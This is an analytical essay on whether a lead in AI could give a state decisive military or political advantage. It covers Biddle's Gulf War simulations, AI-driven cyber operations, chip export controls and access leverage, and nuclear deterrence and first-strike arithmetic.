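AI agents can search designs, write control software and run simulations, so a state might develop new weapons sooner. But they cannot speed up everything. Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a new weapon may need large amounts of power and slow, costly physical experiments, may be hard to fit into existing forces, and may not work correctly in the field.

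A missile program might take ten years: four for design and software, and six for flight tests, production and training. If AI made design and software ten times as fast, the program would still take 6.4 years. Saving 3.6 years is a large gain, but it would not leave a rival decades behind.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what a technological lead of decades would mean. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to prepare its defenses in Kuwait. Aschenbrenner says the American-led coalition at best barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that could see through darkness and dust, and it won the ground war in 100 hours.

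In the table, the losses are Aschenbrenner's figures. The troop numbers come from the political scientist Stephen Biddle, in Biddle (1996), *Victory Misunderstood*.

| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 795,000 | Hundreds of thousands |
| Deaths | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | More than 3,000 |

Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's victory over Iraq to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. His argument is explicitly about superintelligence, with billions of automated scientists. But the analogy also appeals to people who worry about weaker AI, because the coalition won overwhelmingly with weapons that were each only somewhat better than their Iraqi counterparts.

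### Biddle's reply

Biddle's article undermines the analogy, though it was written long before anyone applied the analogy to AI. Even the numbers do not match, since Biddle finds that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theater as a whole. That advantage does not explain the result either, because in several important battles the attackers had no local advantage in numbers and still destroyed the defenders with almost no losses.

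Technology alone does not explain the outcome of the Gulf War. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and the elite Republican Guard fought back when attacked. US Marines in tanks of a 1960s design, without the army's advanced sights and armor, lost fewer tanks than the army did. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, US Army units with the M1A1 tanks it used in the war almost always lost to American troops playing an enemy equipped with Soviet-designed T-72s.

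Biddle concludes that the coalition's technology was devastating because skilled troops used it against an Iraqi army that made serious mistakes. The Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles marked the tanks' positions on the flat desert and could not stop a shell. The Guard's forward observers also failed to warn the main force of the attack, so many crews were out of their tanks when it began. Iraqi incompetence alone does not explain the result either, because other armies had fought about as badly without losing so one-sidedly.

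Biddle tested this with a detailed computer simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry with fewer than 70 armored vehicles destroyed a Republican Guard brigade. Analysts changed the technology and the mistakes, then reran the simulation.

| American technology | Mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Iraqis poorly dug in and not warned, as in the real battle | 2 |
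| Full | Iraqis not warned | 5 |
| Full | Iraqis poorly dug in | About 2 |
| Full | None | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Iraqis poorly dug in and not warned | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Iraqis poorly dug in | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Iraqis poorly dug in and not warned | 40 |
| Full | Both Iraqi mistakes, but Americans arrive strung out | More than 25 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their attacking force despite having the same technology. A properly dug-in tank stayed out of sight until the Americans came close, so their long-range sights were useless. But when the Americans had all their technology, one mistake was enough for disaster for the Iraqis. Biddle therefore describes technology as a wedge that widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but has much less effect between armies of equal skill.

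If AI works the same way, a leader would gain most against already weak opponents and least against a competent rival. It is unclear which China would be. Its armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds that Chinese military writers on the Gulf War mention the quality of personnel but treat joint operations as the main lesson, and so underrate skill.

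Biddle's result might not fully apply to AI. The simulation covered a single desert battle and tested only two Iraqi mistakes and two technologies, and a tank hidden from another tank's sights may be visible to a drone overhead. AI could also supply some of the skill that an army lacks. Software that showed a commander where to dig in, or detected that an observer had stopped reporting, would have helped the Iraqis more than the Americans. AI might therefore narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, provided that the unskilled ones could get it and would follow its advice.

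### Cyber operations

A better model can change cyber operations sooner than other areas of military power, because a state doesn't have to build factories before using it. The state needs models, computing power to run them and people who know what they want from a rival's networks. With these, it might read the rival's messages, disrupt its supplies or blind its air defenses before an attack.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave them access through Project Glasswing to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found that how much better the model is at finding flaws in practice was unclear.

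A seven-month lead over the trend in April implies that ordinary progress would have produced the same ability by about November. But on June 9 Anthropic had already launched a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A state that controlled such a model would have had months rather than years to use its lead, though it could have done a lot of spying in that time.

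Google DeepMind's results on encryption are narrower. RSA is a widely used method for encrypting messages and signing documents, and its security depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that in November the company said its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an old version of RSA with 1,024-bit keys. The agents needed only weeks to find them. One lets attackers bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk.

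More than a decade earlier, US standards had ruled out new signatures and encryption with keys that short. Up-to-date systems should therefore be safe from these weaknesses, but old equipment and old secrets may not be. An intelligence service that recorded a rival's encrypted messages years ago might now be able to read some of them, and the rival can't re-encrypt the recorded copies. The results also suggest that AI could find weaknesses in methods still in general use, but they do not show that it has.

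### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models. In October Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Foreign intelligence services can no longer use those flaws against updated systems.

Elsewhere the repairs are much slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total had a confirmed repair. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings doesn't have the hundreds of engineers that a large company can assign to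 repairs.

By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of them, a share that had barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

A software patch does nothing until somebody installs it, and installing it can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed a November outage at the National Security Agency to hurried patching, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Power companies and hospitals have good reasons to test an update before installing it, but attackers can exploit the unpatched flaw in the meantime.

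A leading state therefore gains most while it knows about flaws that its rivals have not repaired. But it has to choose between using a flaw and repairing it at home, because publishing a repair also reveals the flaw to rivals. The United States has a lot to repair because so much of its economy is online. An attacker also can't be sure that a flaw will still exist when a war starts, or that an attack will disable its target. Jim Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would have to work against many systems at once, including some that aren't connected to the internet.

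### Whether a lead of months is enough

By Aschenbrenner's figures, a century of military progress would take less than a decade, so research would run at least ten times as fast as before. At that speed, a lead of two to three years would be worth roughly 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the gap in the Gulf War. Dan Wang estimates the American lead at six to nine months, which would be worth only about five to seven and a half years.

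Military progress would have to run 27 to 60 times as fast as before to turn a lead of six to nine months into a gap of 20 to 30 years. Physical tests, production and training would have to speed up along with design. Aschenbrenner says a lead of months could be decisive, but only in a rapid intelligence explosion, in which those months separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. In that scenario, AI becomes superintelligent almost at once. The scenario also includes disarming an opponent's nuclear forces, which is a separate and harder problem.

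Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage may require a large gap in AI capability, such as being at level 30 when competitors are at level 15. If AI improves in many small steps and rivals stay a step or two behind, nobody gets that gap, however capable the leader's systems become. People who favor a race to AGI seem to assume instead that some particular level gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone at the level below.

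They give several reasons why rivals might stay close. Pushing the frontier forward may get harder with each step. Followers can also train on the output of the leader's models or steal the models themselves. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five can stop top-priority operations by well-resourced states. Pimpale adds that if AI takes months or years to become superintelligent, several projects are likely to be approaching superintelligence at the same time.

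Stealing a model can only partly close the gap between rivals, because the thief doesn't also get the chips, sensor data, weapons and trained staff that make a system like Maven useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that an AI that kept finding better training methods could open a large lead. Their argument concerns total domination, but a smaller gap could still matter in a crisis if it lets one side track ships that the other cannot, or read the other's orders for a few weeks.

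### The cost of adoption

How long a military lead lasts also depends on how hard the new method is to adopt. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that adoption requires both money and organizational change. Organizational change is often harder, because a force may have to retrain its people, promote a different kind of officer and give up the methods that made its present leaders successful. The more money and organizational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the longer those who have mastered it keep their advantage.

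Aircraft carriers demanded a lot of both. Britain built the first ones during the First World War, but the United States and Japan overtook it between the wars. They did more to work out how to launch many planes at once and to build fleets around their carriers.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). If military AI stays close to commercial AI, many countries will be able to afford it, and a first mover will struggle to keep its lead. If it depends on special military systems and data, it will spread more slowly. The Iran war suggests that the same system can be close to commercial AI and still depend on special military systems. Claude was a commercial product before it became part of Maven, and other companies sell similar models. But the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage,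 and took nine years to develop it into the system used in the Iran war.

Even then, the organization lagged behind the software in two ways that a better model would not have fixed. The target database was decades old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that people to do it were already hard to find in 2017.

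If adoption takes years, a rival that matches American models within nine months could still be far behind in using them. Slow adoption favors the United States wherever its forces have already reorganized, but it also means a new American model may do little for those forces before China has one just as good. Rivals can learn from wars they don't fight in, too. Chinese officers studied the Gulf War, and they can study the Iran war as well.

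## How control over access to AI gives leverage over other states

Most countries will never build a leading AI model, however well their armies and ministries learn to use one. They depend on chips, data centers and models from a few companies, and the governments with authority over those companies can set conditions on the supply. The mechanism has four steps:

1. A few companies in one or two countries supply most of the world's AI chips, cloud computing and leading models.
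2. Other countries come to depend on these products in their economies and armed forces.
3. The supplying government makes access conditional, or threatens to.
4. Other governments change their policies or alliances to keep their access.

In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 percent, according to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, which left about 10 percent for everyone else. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) puts Europe's share at 5 percent and European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

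The fourth step is harder to show, because governments seldom admit that they gave way. The United Arab Emirates is probably the clearest case. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, used to buy Huawei equipment and invest in Chinese technology firms. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove the equipment and sold the investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The country sided with the United States on AI but did not otherwise break with China, which is still one of its main trading partners.

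### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in a 2019 article in the journal *International Security*. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs because everyone gains from joining the network that others already use. A state can turn a hub into a weapon if it has legal authority over the hub and agencies capable of using that authority. Farrell and Newman call this weaponized interdependence, and they distinguish two effects:

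- The **chokepoint effect** is the ability to cut others off from the network, or to threaten to.
- The **panopticon effect** is the ability to learn what others are doing from the information that passes through the hub.

*Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) gives the usual example, SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, US Treasury officials obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program three years later, though the disconnection was only one of many sanctions.

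In AI, the strength of each effect depends on what the supplier controls.

| What the supplier controls | If the supplier cuts it off | What the supplier can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Installed chips keep working, but the country can't add more | Who buys chips, and how many |
| Cloud computing | Work stops at once | Who rents computing power, and how much |
| Models that the developer runs | Access stops at once | Potentially what users ask and which files they submit |

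A chip embargo weakens its target gradually. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, a country that could buy no more chips would fall to an eighth of its former share in three years.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

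It formally withdrew most of that rule in November 2026 and added new controls, which took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. These are meant to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). American officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Alibaba and ByteDance could therefore train their flagship models in Southeast Asia on chips that nobody could legally ship to China, a practice described in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China AI competition.

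Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. At full speed and 16-bit precision, that many would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations. Below the threshold, Chinese companies can get enough computing power for small jobs but very little for training a leading model. The threshold applies to a single data center or a linked group, so Chinese companies may still be able to run many copies of a finished model by renting smaller amounts at unlinked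 sites.

The rule also puts pressure on countries that are not its main target. Exporters now need licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, none of which is under an American arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. Sales to qualifying American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. This gives the five governments a reason to host American data centers instead of building their own, and hosting them would make these countries more dependent on the United States. The rule also adds to the panopticon effect, because data centers must now find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

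Withholding chips from a rival gives a state leverage only if it offers to restore the supply. The rule's stated aim is to deny companies from countries of concern the means to train advanced models. If Washington would refuse to sell whatever Beijing did, Beijing would have no reason to make concessions. The H200 chip is the nearest thing to a test of an offer to restore supply.

In January 2026 the US government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, and it collected a 25 percent tariff on them. But in July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The Chinese government was also rationing the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported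 that American licenses were understood to allow ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 each, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

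Threatening to withhold Nvidia's H200 chips gives the United States little leverage over China, because the Chinese government is already limiting how many its companies import. China would probably care more about the newer chips, which the United States has not offered.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April made early access valuable. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Organizations without access had to wait while others repaired their software.

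Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports that, less than two weeks after that announcement, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to both Mythos and Fable, the more limited public version. In June the government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. The government later lifted both restrictions.

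The allied governments had permission to use Mythos but did not have its weights, the numbers needed to run it on their own computers, so they had no protection when Washington changed its mind. Using a model that someone else runs can also reveal secrets. A government that wants to use Mythos to look for flaws in its power grid's software may have to send that software to an American company.

The episode is strong evidence of a chokepoint effect, since one order cut off users around the world, including allies. But there is no sign that Washington asked the allies for anything in return, so it is weak evidence of coercive leverage. The order might even have reduced American leverage, because a threat works best when the other side believes that cooperating will spare it the harm, and the fifteen countries lost access without having refused anything.

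### Options for middle powers

Winter-Levy and colleagues set out four scenarios for middle powers, countries that have some influence in AI but are far behind the United States and China. The scenarios differ in how fast the frontier advances and in the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

When progress is fast and the premium is large, the result is "Chokepoint World". One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, partly because it has learned to stop rivals from training their models on its outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls further ahead of China, and its security agencies push to limit who can use the best models. Allied governments may get special access, but the public does not. The other scenarios are "Tiered Access", with slower progress and a large premium;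 "Transform or Die", with fast progress and a small premium; and "Adopt for Advantage", with slower progress and a small premium.

The extra value of the best models over free ones matters more for leverage than speed does. Suppose a country gains $50 billion a year from using the best models and would gain $40 billion from the best free ones. Losing access to the best models would cost it $10 billion a year, so it should refuse any demand that would cost more than that. If the free models were worth only $10 billion a year to it, the same threat could win concessions costing up to $40 billion a year.

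Researchers recommend different responses for middle powers. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries can compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. That advice is most useful if they can count on getting the models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, including specializing in one part of the supply chain and aligning with a superpower. Alignment brings advanced technology quickly and saves the cost of developing it at home. But Chatham House warns that junior partners have little room to maneuver if the superpower's priorities change, a problem that the fifteen countries with access to Mythos encountered within two weeks.

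Winter-Levy and colleagues find that controlling a chokepoint is valuable to a country in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. Few countries have one, and having one does not guarantee independence. The Netherlands is home to ASML, but both it and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China in 2023 after the United States pressed them to. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some legal authority over their sale. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main levers give it only limited influence.

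### What experts expect by 2035

Analysts disagree about whether the supply of AI will stay concentrated enough to provide such leverage. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* presented a survey of more than 350 foreign policy leaders worldwide with knowledge of fields such as AI, security and law. Respondents predicted, on scales from 0 to 100, how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be in 2035 and how coherent its governance would be by then.

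Most respondents agreed on governance, with more than 80 percent giving a score below 50 and an average score of 32. They were divided on concentration. About 46 percent expected two or three actors to be capable of building frontier models, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other organizations to be able to. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60.

The survey also asked what would change these forecasts:

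| Event | Expected effect on the ability to build frontier AI | Respondents who expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Government takeover of a leading lab, or a serious accident | More concentrated | Over 60% |
| Major release of an open frontier model, or a computing coalition in the Global South | More widespread | Over 65% |
| Conflict between the United States and China | More concentrated | 53% |
| Binding international treaty | More concentrated | 43% |

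The treaty result surprised the researchers. They suggest that respondents were thinking of nuclear agreements, which limited how many states could have nuclear weapons. A similar AI treaty could strengthen the leverage of states that already have the technology.

The respondents were not a random sample of experts, and a slider score is not a probability. The definitions also leave a large gap. If ten developers built frontier models, a country that lost one supplier could turn to another, so leverage might be weak even though most countries still depended on foreign suppliers. Still, people who study the question professionally are almost evenly divided, which is good reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

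### Three pictures of the international order

Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) describes an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. They expect AI power to concentrate in the United States and China, which they describe as the centers of two AI empires that can make other countries dependent even without building alliances or using force. Unlike ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy, frontier AI needs scarce energy, minerals, chips and capital. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt compare control over these resources with Britain's control of coaling stations, shipping lanes, telegraph cables and sterling finance in the nineteenth century.

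They also expect the empires to be expensive. 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) reports their view that a great power can afford two of technological leadership, global military commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. The United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, more than the $874 billion it spent on defense. It has the best chips but an aging power grid, while China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips.

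Andrew Watt, who writes on European economic policy, objects that debt is not a crushing burden for a government that borrows in the currency it issues. His objection weakens the comparison with Britain after 1945, but part of the trilemma still holds even for such a government, because electricians and engineers who are building data centers cannot build warships or hospitals at the same time.

Anthropic presents the outcome as a choice for American policymakers, with two scenarios for 2028:

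| | American lead defended | China nearly level |
|---|---|---|
| US policy | Tighter chip controls; action against the copying of American models | Loopholes stay open or controls loosen |
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| AI used in other countries | Mostly American | Cheap Chinese models in Huawei and Alibaba data centers, especially in poorer countries |
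| Who gains leverage | Washington, over Beijing on AI rules, security and trade | Beijing, over the markets that use its data centers |

The second scenario illustrates how a state can gain leverage without having the best model. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on a cheap Chinese system depends on China even if the system is second-rate. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from most of the policies it recommends. The first scenario also assumes that a commanding lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, but in June, a month after Anthropic published it, the US government cut allies off from Anthropic's models.

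RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) covers a wider range of outcomes. Its eight illustrative scenarios differ in how centralized AGI development is and in whether the United States, its adversaries or neither comes out ahead. This range makes it more useful for planning than the other two sources, but less useful as a forecast. Parts of it may not apply to systems weaker than AGI, whereas the *Foreign Affairs* essay describes dependence that already exists. The essay and Anthropic's first scenario both describe the concentrated world that slightly fewer than half of the CFR survey's respondents expect.

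### Substitutes and domestic chips

A government that loses access to an American model can download an open-weight one, usually Chinese, that is some months behind. The downloaded model keeps working even if relations with its developer's country worsen, because the government has its own copy of the weights. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the period in which American leadership can shape the spread of AI as short and probably shrinking.

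Chips are much harder to replace. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. James reports that Chinese-made chips have cornered China's market, but they could do so while supply remains short. China's domestic chip program limits what Washington can threaten, even though it doesn't bring China level with the United States. Smuggling limits Washington's threats further. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

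### Chinese counter-leverage

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 the Chinese government announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of them. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

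In that exchange, both sides used a chokepoint and gave something up. Washington has been scaling back its threats so that adversaries will not cripple vital parts of the American economy, according to *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter. Leverage from AI is likely to work better against small countries with nothing similar to withhold than against China.

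### Companies with their own interests

The American government also has to work through companies whose interests differ from its own. Nvidia makes money by selling chips, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November, lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China. He said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Johnson reports that the Chinese company Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia's chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

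Anthropic favors strict controls on China, but in late 2025 and early 2026 it clashed with the Pentagon over the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Segal adds that companies could use a chokepoint for their own ends, by cutting a weaker state off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. The state would face the same pressure as if Washington had ordered the cutoff, but it would have to bargain with a company.

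## Whether nuclear weapons limit what a leader can gain

A country that depends on foreign chips and models may still be able to destroy the supplier's cities with nuclear weapons. That protects it only if it has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If AI can't take that ability away, even a country with a very large lead in AI is limited in what it can gain.

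### Fearon's argument

The political scientist James Fearon makes the case for such limits in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon means the argument to cover everything from today's AI to superintelligence. It runs as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.
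2. Invading such a state is therefore extremely dangerous, however advanced the invader's economy and conventional forces are.
3. The invader can escape the danger only by destroying almost all the weapons in a first strike, or by stopping almost all of those the victim fires back.
4. Either task requires thousands of steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against the real target.
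5. The defender can respond with decoys, hiding places and other ways to deliver a bomb, many of them cheap.

Fearon concludes that AI will not let a leader conquer a well-prepared nuclear state, or coerce it over anything it considers vital.

His main example is North Korea. It has about 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its weapons program. The example doesn't clearly show the effect of nuclear weapons, because nobody invaded North Korea between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It had China as an ally, and its conventional weapons threatened Seoul.

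Fearon compares a great-power conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where size, strength and skill decide the winner, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces.

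A simple calculation shows what AI would have to change. Let *V* be what a state gains by winning a dispute and *L* what it loses in a nuclear war, with giving way counted as zero. Standing firm is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below

*V* ÷ (*V* + *L*)

If *L* is 99 times *V*, the state should accept a risk of up to 1 percent. A rival that cares more about the dispute might have an *L* only nine times its *V*. It should accept up to 10 percent and would win the auction. Better drones or faster growth do not help the first state unless they change its *V* or *L*. But if AI protected the first state's cities so well that its *L* fell to four times its *V*, it could accept a risk of up to 20 percent and outbid the rival. Real leaders don't calculate this precisely, and they may misjudge how much risk the other side will accept.

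### The odds of a complete first strike

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 launchers and has probability *p* of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is *p*²⁰⁰, and the average number of surviving launchers is 200 × (1 − *p*).

The table also shows how many warheads the attack would take, based on an estimate that one modern submarine-launched warhead has about a 90 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. The estimate comes from *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *International Security*.

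| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Success rate per silo | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 90% | Less than one in a billion | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 3 | 600 | 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 800 | 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 |

An attacker who wanted a 99 percent chance of complete success could afford only about one failure in 20,000 attempts.

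Decoys force the attacker to spread its warheads over more targets. With 600 warheads, it can aim three at each of the 200 silos. If the defender adds 100 decoys that look exactly like silos, each target gets only two warheads, and the chance of destroying every silo falls from 82 to 13 percent. With 400 decoys, each target gets one warhead, and about 20 silos survive. The attacker could try to identify the real silos and aim three warheads at each. But if it had even a 1 percent chance of mistaking each silo for a decoy, its chance of destroying them all would be 11 percent.

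A single software error or unnoticed change in the defender's routine could also make many attacks fail at once. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw that leaves 20 launchers untouched. The chance of complete success with three warheads per silo then falls only from 82 to 78 percent, but no number of extra warheads can raise it above 95 percent.

Correlation can help the attacker too. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that all 200 attacks succeed and a 1 percent chance that they all fail, leaving every launcher intact. The success rate per launcher is still 99 percent, but the chance of complete success is also 99 percent, rather than the 13 percent it would be if the attacks were independent. Testing each missile and sensor separately would not reveal how likely the attacks are to fail together, which is why Fearon stresses that a full rehearsal is impossible.

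### Lieber and Press on counterforce

Attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces are called counterforce. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making such attacks easier. States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. Hardening is less effective now that warheads are more accurate than in 1985, when a submarine-launched warhead had only about a 9 percent chance of destroying a silo. Better sensors are making hiding less effective, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War.

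Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, describes two further effects of accuracy. In the past, a warhead that missed could explode close enough to wreck the next one, so attackers could not simply send several to the same silo. Accurate warheads avoid this problem. They can also be less powerful and explode high enough to avoid most fallout, so a strike might kill far fewer civilians and tempt leaders more in a crisis.

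None of this required advanced AI. But the evidence is much stronger for silos, whose locations are known, than for hidden weapons. Ludvik notes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data about Soviet submarines, and that they concede their results on finding North Korea's mobile missiles don't carry over directly to Russia or China. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) argues that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for calling American missile submarines vulnerable. Even striking a silo accomplishes little if its owner launches the missile before the attacker's warhead lands.

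Lieber and Press expect the strongest countries to keep their nuclear forces safe and weaker ones to struggle, so their sharpest disagreement with Fearon is over small arsenals like North Korea's. Ludvik points out that strong states have considered disarming small nuclear powers but have never done it, even when the small power's weapons might not have survived an attack.

### Which claims require superintelligence

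In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. He expects that a lead of a couple of years would let a country use superintelligence to find even the quietest submarines, sabotage nuclear forces with mouse-sized drones, and build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile in robot factories. Like his Gulf War analogy, this argument is of little use for judging AI that stays short of superintelligence.

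*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance, for example by revealing the location of nuclear-armed submarines or stopping all incoming missiles. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue rivals while their nuclear weapons still worked. It could come from advanced drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure.

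Subnuclear dominance seems more attainable with weaker AI, but Fearon's auction limits what a leader could gain from it. A country that had just lost its power grid and water supply would probably consider its vital interests at stake and could threaten nuclear retaliation. The leader would have more freedom to use subnuclear weapons on a small scale.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that AI short of superintelligence could undermine deterrence. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth by automating engineering and office work, even without progress in robotics. The leader could then afford enough satellites to watch the oceans and enough interceptors to stop the missiles that survived its attack.

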